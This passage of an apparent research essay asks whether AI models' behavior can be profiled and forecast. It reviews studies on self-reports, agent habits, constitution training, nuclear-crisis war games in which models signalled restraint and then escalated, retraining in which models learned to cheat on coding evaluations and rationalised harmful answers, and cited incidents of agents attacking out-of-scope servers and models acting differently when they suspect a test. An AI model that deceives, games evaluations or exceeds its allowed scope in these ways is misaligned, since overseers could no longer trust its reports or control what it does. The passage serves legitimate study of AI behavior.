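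A flat denial is sometimes correct. Every model said it would never use the forbidden tools in PropensityBench, and some never did in the final test. Blandfort and Pawar left these cases out of their correlations because there is nothing to rank when the rate is always zero. The denials were still little help in predicting which models would use the tools, because the models that did use them gave the same answer. Likewise, a government's assurance that it wants peace is weak evidence of its intentions if every government gives the same assurance.

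### What these correlations compare

The cross-model mean's 0.53 and Mischel's 0.3 don't show that AI models are more predictable than people, because they measure different things. A human trait correlation shows whether people who score higher on a trait do more of something than other people. Blandfort and Pawar's correlations are calculated across situations for one model at a time, and show whether a forecast picks out the situations in which that model is most likely to act. Kocielnik and colleagues compared different settings of the same model, so their 0.40 isn't equivalent to the human figure of 0.47 either.

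In a hypothetical example, two models misbehave at different rates in three situations, and a forecaster knows the average rate for other models.

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Model B | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Average of other models | 15% | 30% | 60% |

The average of the other models correlates perfectly with both A and B, because all three rows rise in the same proportion, but it doesn't show that B misbehaves twice as often as A. A profile that described B as generally misbehaving twice as often would be correct and useful for choosing between them. It would still score zero on Blandfort and Pawar's measure, because it doesn't distinguish one situation from another.

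The weak results for self-reports in their study therefore don't show that self-reports are useless for comparing models. Kocielnik and colleagues think self-reports can help in choosing between models, since differences in models' self-reports were related to differences in their behavior. Contreras compared more models, used human ratings, and found almost no such relation, except perhaps for verbosity. The two studies looked at different behaviors, so both could be right. A developer would still need to check that the relation holds for the behavior they care about.

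### Does an outside analyst help where models differ?

As with leaders, a profile should be most useful where models behave differently. If all models act alike in a situation, a developer can forecast a new model's behavior from theirs without a profile. The correlations behind the averages differ widely among the nine evaluations.

| Behavior | Self-report | Model with its own record | Analyst with the same record | Cross-model mean |
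|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a wrong answer for points | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| Answering correctly | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Giving up a correct answer | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Using a forbidden tool | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Handing an airline customer to a human | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Treating applicants differently by demographic group | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.04 | 0.31 |
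| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | 0.19 | not tested | not tested | 0.30 |
| Breaking an airline's rules for a customer | 0.01 | 0.15 | −0.12 | −0.09 |

The cross-model mean is excellent at the top of the table and worthless at the bottom. Models mostly find the same subjects hard, but they break the airline's rules in different situations. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation in behavior is specific to one model:

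model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation with the cross-model mean, and c is the highest correlation a perfect forecast could reach, given the random noise in the measured rates. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. The estimated share ranges from about 0.04 for correct answers to about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. Because the share is calculated from r, the cross-model mean must predict poorly wherever the share is high, so its poor performance there isn't a separate finding.

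So far, an analyst who has studied the individual model has not done better in those cases. The model-specific share was highest for breaking the airline's rules, treating applicants differently and handing customers to a human. On these, the analyst scored −0.12, −0.04 and 0.22, and the cross-model mean scored −0.09, 0.31 and 0.38. When given the record as one block of text, the analyst scored 0.04, 0.03 and 0.14. The record helped with lying and with choosing wrong answers for points, but the other models' behavior was already a better guide to both.

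This is discouraging for profiling, but the test put the analyst at a disadvantage. The analyst had to extrapolate from one model's behavior in other conditions, while the cross-model mean used other models' behavior in the very condition being forecast. A developer could not calculate that mean for a situation in which no model had been tested. The analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, was also older than most of the models it profiled, and a stronger analyst might find patterns that it missed. The two airline evaluations had only seven conditions per model in the final test. With so few, the correlation for a single model can easily be off by 0.4, so small differences between methods mean little.

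There is also weak evidence that self-predictions capture something specific to each model. When the models saw the exact questions, their self-predictions added a little predictive power beyond the cross-model mean. Most of the gain came from sycophancy and the treatment of applicants, and models differ a great deal on the second. Even this gain may come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge. A better test would give an analyst the cross-model mean and the model's record, and score only how well the analyst predicts the model's departures from the mean.

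*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) builds the outside profile with statistics, and its method is the closest parallel to an operational code. An observer infers a model's beliefs from some of its outputs, then uses them to predict actions the observer has not seen. In the harder tests, the observer learned from two ways of framing a decision and predicted behavior under a third, or learned from two subject areas and predicted behavior in a third. More capable models were more predictable, and the observer needed less information about each new setting to predict them. This result is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's, because a model can behave more coherently without describing itself any better.

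The observer's predictions concerned fairly simple decisions, some with stated betting odds or thresholds, which are much easier to predict than a long negotiation with an airline customer. Preferences inferred from a model's answers can also fail to predict its actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions, then used the estimates to predict outcomes in the last round of economic games, when there was no later round to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own earnings. The size and effect of the errors about the partner's earnings and the environment depended on the game and the model.

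## Is an AI system's character stable enough to profile?

A profile of an AI model can be accurate when an analyst writes it and still lead to a wrong forecast, because the model may behave differently on a new kind of task, under new instructions or after more training. Blandfort and Pawar's outside analyst faced only part of this problem, since the models did not change between the record it read and the behavior it had to forecast. Other research has looked for character that lasts across tasks and for conditions under which it changes.

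### Working habits across thousands of runs

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 records of AI agents at work. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by running commands or searching files. The records covered 80 models and 12 kinds of task. The researchers measured 318 features in a balanced sample of 27,803 runs. About a third were word counts, much like those that Hermann and Winter applied to political speeches. The rest measured how often and in what order an agent took steps such as planning, analyzing and checking its work.

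The researchers adjusted for the task and for the software that ran the agent, then kept a feature only if it passed three tests. First, when they randomly split a model's runs on one task into halves, the two halves' averages had to correlate at 0.7 or higher across models and tasks. Second, differences between models on one task had to correlate with those on other tasks at an average of 0.3 or higher. Third, at least 10 percent of the remaining variation had to lie between models rather than between runs of the same model. Of the 318 features, 179 were stable within tasks, 118 of those were also stable across tasks, and 79 passed all three tests.

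The 79 features fell into six groups. "Planful" models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, state what they will do next at almost every step, while GPT-5.1 tends to act without announcing a plan. "Deliberate" models analyze each result before they act again. The other four groups concern language habits, such as writing "we" and "please" or using absolute words like "never." These habits barely matched the models' own answers to a Big Five questionnaire. For instance, energetic language correlated with self-reported extraversion at only 0.07.

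Models therefore have lasting habits, but a habit that passes these tests may still be of little use for predicting a single run. A feature meets the 10 percent threshold if two runs by the same model correlate at only 0.10 on it. By the averaging formula that defenders of human traits use, that implies a correlation of 0.77 between averages of 30 runs.

The traits also have little to do with the decisions that worry developers most. "Responsible," the researchers' name for the group that includes "we" and "please," measures a manner of writing, not whether a model follows rules. The runs came from 21 benchmark tests, although Zhao and colleagues describe their records as coming from "the wild." The records therefore don't show whether the same habits appear when ordinary people use the models.

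People who use a chatbot every day may feel that they know its character without measuring it. In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) asks what they recognize when they call a reply "so Claude." Suppose readers could identify typical Claude replies on unfamiliar tasks, with the brand name hidden and favorite phrases removed, and could anticipate how a reply would develop. Loi argues that the best explanation would then be a real set of dispositions rather than a stereotype. Listeners can similarly recognize a David Gilmour guitar solo they have never heard before. A more speculative idea is that a compact pattern of activity inside the model might produce this character. Researchers could test that by strengthening or weakening the pattern and checking whether readers find the replies more or less typical.

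Loi presents no data and accepts that readers may recognize only verbal tics. Even if they recognize more than that, it may not help them predict what Claude will do, just as a listener who knows Gilmour's style can't tell which song he will play next. To test whether familiarity helps with forecasting, researchers could ask regular users to predict whether Claude would refuse a certain request or give way in a certain argument, and compare their accuracy with that of people who know only other chatbots.

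### Does an ethical outlook carry over to new cases?

Developers often train a model on a constitution, a written statement of the principles it should follow. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested how far the effects of such training extend beyond its examples. They started with a small Mistral model that they had trained to help with anything. More than 90 percent of its replies to harmful requests were unsafe. They then wrote four constitutions. The first three based moral judgments on consequences, on duties and rules, and on the virtues of a good person. The fourth made the AI subordinate to human authority.

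For each constitution, the researchers trained one version of the model on a broad range of harmful requests, one on harassment alone, and one on illegal acts alone. Every version learned from 500 safety examples and 500 ordinary ones. The narrow training carried over well to other harmful requests. Even the least successful narrow version gave harmful replies about 56 percentage points less often than the starting model. The improvement extended to kinds of request the researchers had removed from the training examples, such as requests for misinformation.

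The constitutions did not carry over equally well, however. The virtue version was the safest after broad training, but the consequentialist version was the safest after training on harassment alone. A developer who compared constitutions only on familiar cases might therefore choose the wrong one for unfamiliar cases.

Del Pinal and colleagues also tested whether each version had acquired the outlook of its constitution or had just become generally well behaved. They gave the models 360 statements to accept or reject, such as one about always following moral rules whatever the consequences. Consequentialist training made the model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with rule-based ones, and rule-based training did the opposite. The researchers scored how clearly each version favored its own outlook on a scale from 2 to 8, where random rankings would average 5. The consequentialist,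 rule-based and virtue versions scored between 6 and 8, but the subordinate ones scored 4 and 5, partly because the broadly trained one hedged so much.

The drop in harmful replies is evidence about behavior. The evidence for a distinct ethical outlook is weaker because it consists of statements a model accepts about itself, and such self-reports have predicted behavior poorly elsewhere. A better test would use practical dilemmas in which the four constitutions recommend different actions.

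### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had AI models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games had 329 turns in total and produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. In nine games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory would win.

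On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then declared an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and separately chose an action, which could be different. The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, including these:

| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| Complete surrender | −95 |
| Return to the starting positions | 0 |
| All-out conventional war | 100 |
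| Nuclear threat against the opponent's forces | 350 |
| Limited nuclear strike | 450 |
| Threat to destroy major cities | 850 |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1000 |

The models received descriptions of the options without the numbers, and both sides moved at the same time. Actions at the nuclear levels carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that pushed them one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident was told that the escalation was accidental.

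None of the models chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Payne also says in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) that 95 percent of the games involved tactical nuclear use. That figure may be slightly too high, because it counts every choice at 450 or above, and two of the options in that range are threats.

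The rules help explain both results. The side that chose the higher action on a turn generally gained territory, and a lead of five points ended the game. A side that conceded therefore usually lost territory, and escalation was the way to win. The games show how the models behaved under those incentives, which real leaders don't face in such a simple form.

### What the models declared and what they did

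The separate record of signals and actions is something like having Kennedy's or Saddam's private words for every decision. Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points on the ladder.

| Model | Matched the signal | Went further | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

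Claude and GPT-5.2 seem about equally reliable, but when they didn't do what they had signaled, Claude more often did something harsher and GPT-5.2 something milder. In one game against GPT-5.2, Claude announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) but instead threatened to destroy the enemy's cities (850).

Payne argues that Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. Claude matched its signal 84 percent of the time when its action was below 200 on the ladder. It went beyond its signal 70 percent of the time when its action was between 200 and 500, and 60 percent of the time when its action was above 500.

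Some of that contrast comes from the way Payne measured it. The conventional options are about 10 points apart, so a model that announces border incursions (50) and then bombs deep inside enemy territory (90) counts as having matched its signal. Most nuclear options are 75 to 150 points apart, so a difference of a single step counts as a mismatch. Payne also grouped the turns by the action Claude took. Even if a model departs from its signals at random, its high actions will tend to exceed them, because a turn is more likely to land in the high group if the model went further than it said. An opponent needs to know how often Claude goes further after a given signal.

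The signals also couldn't mislead an opponent about the move they accompanied, as a leader's speech before an invasion can. According to Payne's detailed rules, each side saw the other's signal only on the next turn, along with the action. A false signal could still damage or build a reputation.

A game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini shows how a reputation could mislead. The scenario told each side that its rival wanted to overthrow its government. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 signaled a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional attack. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 tended to threaten more than it did, and predicted another conventional attack. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 signaled and chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes (725), which an accident escalated into strategic nuclear war. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 was exploiting its reputation for restraint, though he leaves open whether it did so intentionally.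 Desperation would explain the choice just as well, since the choice matched that turn's signal and GPT-5.2's private reasoning was about losing territory with the end of the game near.

### What changed under a deadline

The table leaves out games that a model played against itself when it counts wins. The average action uses the values on the ladder.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
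|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2, which had been much milder than its opponents in open-ended games, became about as aggressive as they were when there was a deadline. Claude's record got much worse as a result, although its own conduct hardly changed. It beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three with a deadline. In one of the losses, Claude had almost enough territory to win outright on turn 11 of 12. It took GPT-5.2's earlier unfulfilled threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

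Six games is a small sample. Even if the deadline had made no difference, the three wins and three losses would have split this neatly between games with and without a deadline about one time in ten by chance. The change in GPT-5.2's actions is stronger evidence than its wins, which largely result from that change because the rules reward escalation.

The deadline may not be the whole cause, because Payne did not run each scenario both with and without one. The open-ended games were about alliances and the rise of new powers, while two of the four deadline scenarios involved a threat to the state's survival. The instructions for one of those two included a statement that success required nuclear action. The race for mineral deposits is a more useful case because its instructions did not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 still reached levels between 450 and 725 in both of those games and won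 them. A direct test would repeat all seven scenarios with only the deadline changed.

### A forecast from the open-ended games

An analyst who had seen only the open-ended games would reasonably have called GPT-5.2 cautious. It reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in only one of its six appearances, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. From that record, the analyst would naturally have forecast about a 17 percent chance of GPT-5.2 reaching that level in each deadline game. It did so in all eight. The analyst's forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.69, where lower is better, while an uninformed forecast of 50 percent for every game would have scored 0.25.

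The same approach would have worked for the other two models, since Claude's average action rose by only 11 points and Gemini's fell by 3. But the analyst could not have known from the open-ended record alone that it was a good guide to these two models and a very bad one to the third.

The other models' behavior predicted GPT-5.2's behavior under a deadline better than its own past behavior did. Under a deadline, Claude and Gemini together averaged 189, close to GPT-5.2's 200, while GPT-5.2's open-ended average was 78. The cross-model mean supports the same conclusion, but the averages here are not independent because the models were reacting to one another.

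Some of GPT-5.2's restraint did survive. It never deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, and reached it twice only because accidents escalated the lesser actions it had chosen. Even when it chose several nuclear strikes, it ruled out population centers in its reasoning. Claude never reached strategic war in 14 appearances, with or without a deadline. That doesn't establish that it never would, because a model that reached strategic war in one game out of five would still have about a 4 percent chance of avoiding it in 14 games.

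OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since. Payne expected this and called for tests of whether the patterns persist across generations.

### Advice depends on the model and the country

Payne's games used fictional states, but an older benchmark from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, asked models for advice about real ones. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2024 on 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. DeepSeek V3, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended escalation significantly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did.

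CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* also found differences by country. Every model was more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising Russia or China. The models strongly favored cooperation too, particularly in American and British policy. CSIS attributes these biases to the training data, which is plausible but would need a separate test. A profile that called one of these models "hawkish" would need to specify which country the model was advising.

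Claude was among the milder models in the CSIS benchmark but an aggressive player in Payne's games. The benchmark tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an adviser to a government, while Payne had Claude Sonnet 4 lead one in a contest that rewards escalation. Either the change of version or the change of task could explain the difference. Payne, however, sees continuity between versions. In his earlier study of repeated games between models, OpenAI's models were excessively cooperative and Google's were ruthless, which resembles how GPT-5.2 and Gemini played without a deadline. Versions of a model may therefore behave alike, but an analyst could not have assumed this for Claude.

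### Retraining

Foreign leaders change through experience, usually over years, whereas a developer can change a model in days, sometimes with unintended effects. Even without a dramatic change, a model's habits drift from one release to the next. In the records that Zhao and colleagues studied, newer models tended to plan more (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and to use less of the cooperative language that the researchers called "responsible" (a correlation of −0.68).

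In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether training a model's character protects it from later training that rewards the opposite behavior. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, on a constitution with five rules. Three covered avoiding harm, honesty and not cheating on evaluations. The other two covered a preference for certain cheeses and a pro-American outlook, which were easy to measure because the original model had neither. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rules. In one experiment, it earned rewards for answering harmful requests when they were disguised in a particular way. In another, it could earn rewards by cheating on programming tasks.

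Character training delayed the harmful answers but did not prevent them. Before this retraining, the original model answered 8 percent of the disguised harmful requests. Halfway through, it answered 82 percent and the character-trained models answered 60 percent, but by the end their rates were about the same. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution on other requests only slowed the change. The character-trained models also learned to cheat on the programming tasks.

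More of the character survived outside the behavior that earned rewards. On simple written tasks unlike the programming ones, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same retraining. The cheese preference mostly lasted, but the pro-American outlook often faded, even when the retraining did not reward breaking the rules. An analyst could not have predicted which traits would last just by reading the constitution.

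The models' reasoning would also have been an unreliable guide. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules did not apply, compared with 34 percent for the original model. They still referred to their principles while acting against them, so someone who profiled their stated beliefs might have noticed little change. Khursheed and colleagues point out that a monitor could look for such excuses. They studied only one small model and rewarded misbehavior far more directly than a developer normally would, so the rates may not apply to commercial systems.

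Commercial models have also broken rules that they knew. In one incident that Khursheed and colleagues cite, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Rewards for misbehavior during training could have contributed to such cases, but the experiments on gpt-oss-20b can't show that they did.

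### A new role

A company can also give a model a new name, job and manner by changing its instructions, without retraining it. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) built 17 characters on the same model and asked them the same 15 questions. The characters sounded very different but were equally accurate on questions of fact. A skeptical character and an earnest one also gave similar advice on two personal problems, sharing eight of the 14 suggestions that Brennan and Cheong listed.

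The remaining advice fitted the characters. For example, when asked about a coworker who takes credit for the user's work, only the skeptical character suggested collecting evidence before going to a manager. If these results hold up, a profile of the underlying model would predict most of the advice but miss some of what the role adds. The results are only illustrations so far, because each character answered each question once, and all in one long conversation.

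Roles may have had more influence in Payne's games, because he gave both leaders a personality. President Alpha was young, cautious and worried about looking weak, while Premier Beta was experienced, cunning and unpredictable. Payne calls Gemini "the Madman" partly because it described its unpredictable reputation as an asset. Yet one of the quotations he uses to illustrate this comes from Claude, playing Beta against itself. Gemini also repeated phrases from Beta's description. Payne replies that each model played both sides and kept its distinctive style in both roles. That is the right check, though separate figures for each role would show how much of each style came from the model.

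Users may encounter a different role from the one a company specified. Brennan and Cheong designed six characters to search an archive. When they moved the system to new software, three of the six were replaced by characters that an AI programming assistant had apparently invented. A profile of the original six would have been out of date before anyone used the system.

### Suspicion of being tested

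Partway through the questions, Brennan and Cheong's skeptical character remarked that it was in a "lightning round" of scenarios, and it later guessed the test's purpose. Other characters often noticed they were being tested too, but the skeptic, whose instructions made it wary of exploitation, was the most vocal, so a model's role may affect how readily it suspects a test. Brennan and Cheong also cite research in which models that recognized a personality test gave more socially desirable answers.

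A model that suspects it is being tested may still act as it would anywhere else. To find out, testers would compare its behavior with and without the suspicion. But if the model mentioned the possibility of a test in 95 percent of 1,000 runs, only 50 runs would be left for comparison, and those would probably be unusual in other ways. A rare kind of misbehavior might not occur in them at all. Testers can also compare the results with records of ordinary use, if the developer has them and privacy rules allow it.

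Foreign leaders also behave differently when they know they are being watched, but unlike a model, they can't treat the whole situation as an exercise. In another incident that Khursheed and colleagues cite, a Claude model justified continuing to attack real targets by arguing that they were simulated. Payne's crises had invented countries and a running score of territory, so a model might well have treated them as a game, in which a nuclear strike kills nobody. If so, the results describe how these models play a game, and forecasting their advice in a real crisis would require other evidence.

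### Would if-then profiles last longer?

Since the same model can act differently in different situations, a profile made of if-then patterns should work better than one made of general traits. A profile of GPT-5.2 might read, "It stays restrained when there is no deadline, even if it is losing, but it will use nuclear weapons if it is behind and time is running out." This description fits Payne's results much better than "cautious" or "aggressive" does. King's College London similarly concludes that testing a model in a single scenario may not be enough.

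But an analyst first has to observe the model in both situations. One who had seen only open-ended games could not have written the second sentence. An analyst who had seen any three of the four deadline scenarios could have forecast that GPT-5.2 would use nuclear weapons in the remaining one. The same analyst might have made that forecast for Claude or Gemini, though, so the pattern is more informative about how GPT-5.2 differs from them without a deadline.

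An if-then profile would probably need correcting rather than replacing after retraining. In the experiments by Khursheed and colleagues, behavior changed most in situations close to the ones that earned rewards. A developer knows what the new training rewarded and could retest similar situations first. The developer would need to retest other situations too, because the pro-American outlook faded even though the new training had nothing to do with it.

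New roles are easier to handle, because the role can become part of the "if." But each added condition multiplies the combinations to test. Ten kinds of situation, five roles, and a choice of deadline or no deadline make 100 combinations, or 3,000 runs at 30 runs each. No one could collect such a record for a president, but a developer can collect one for a model and do so again with every new version. With 30 runs, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way when the true rate is 50 percent. Thirty runs would be enough to detect a change as large as GPT-5.2's but could easily miss behavior that occurs once in a hundred runs.

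Suspicion of being tested is the hardest condition to include in a profile, because it depends on what the model believes about its situation. A tester can set a deadline or assign a role, but can't make the model believe that a test scenario is real. If the model almost always suspects a test, the profile may be accurate for every situation the tester has tried and still omit the most important one, in which the model thinks its actions have real consequences.
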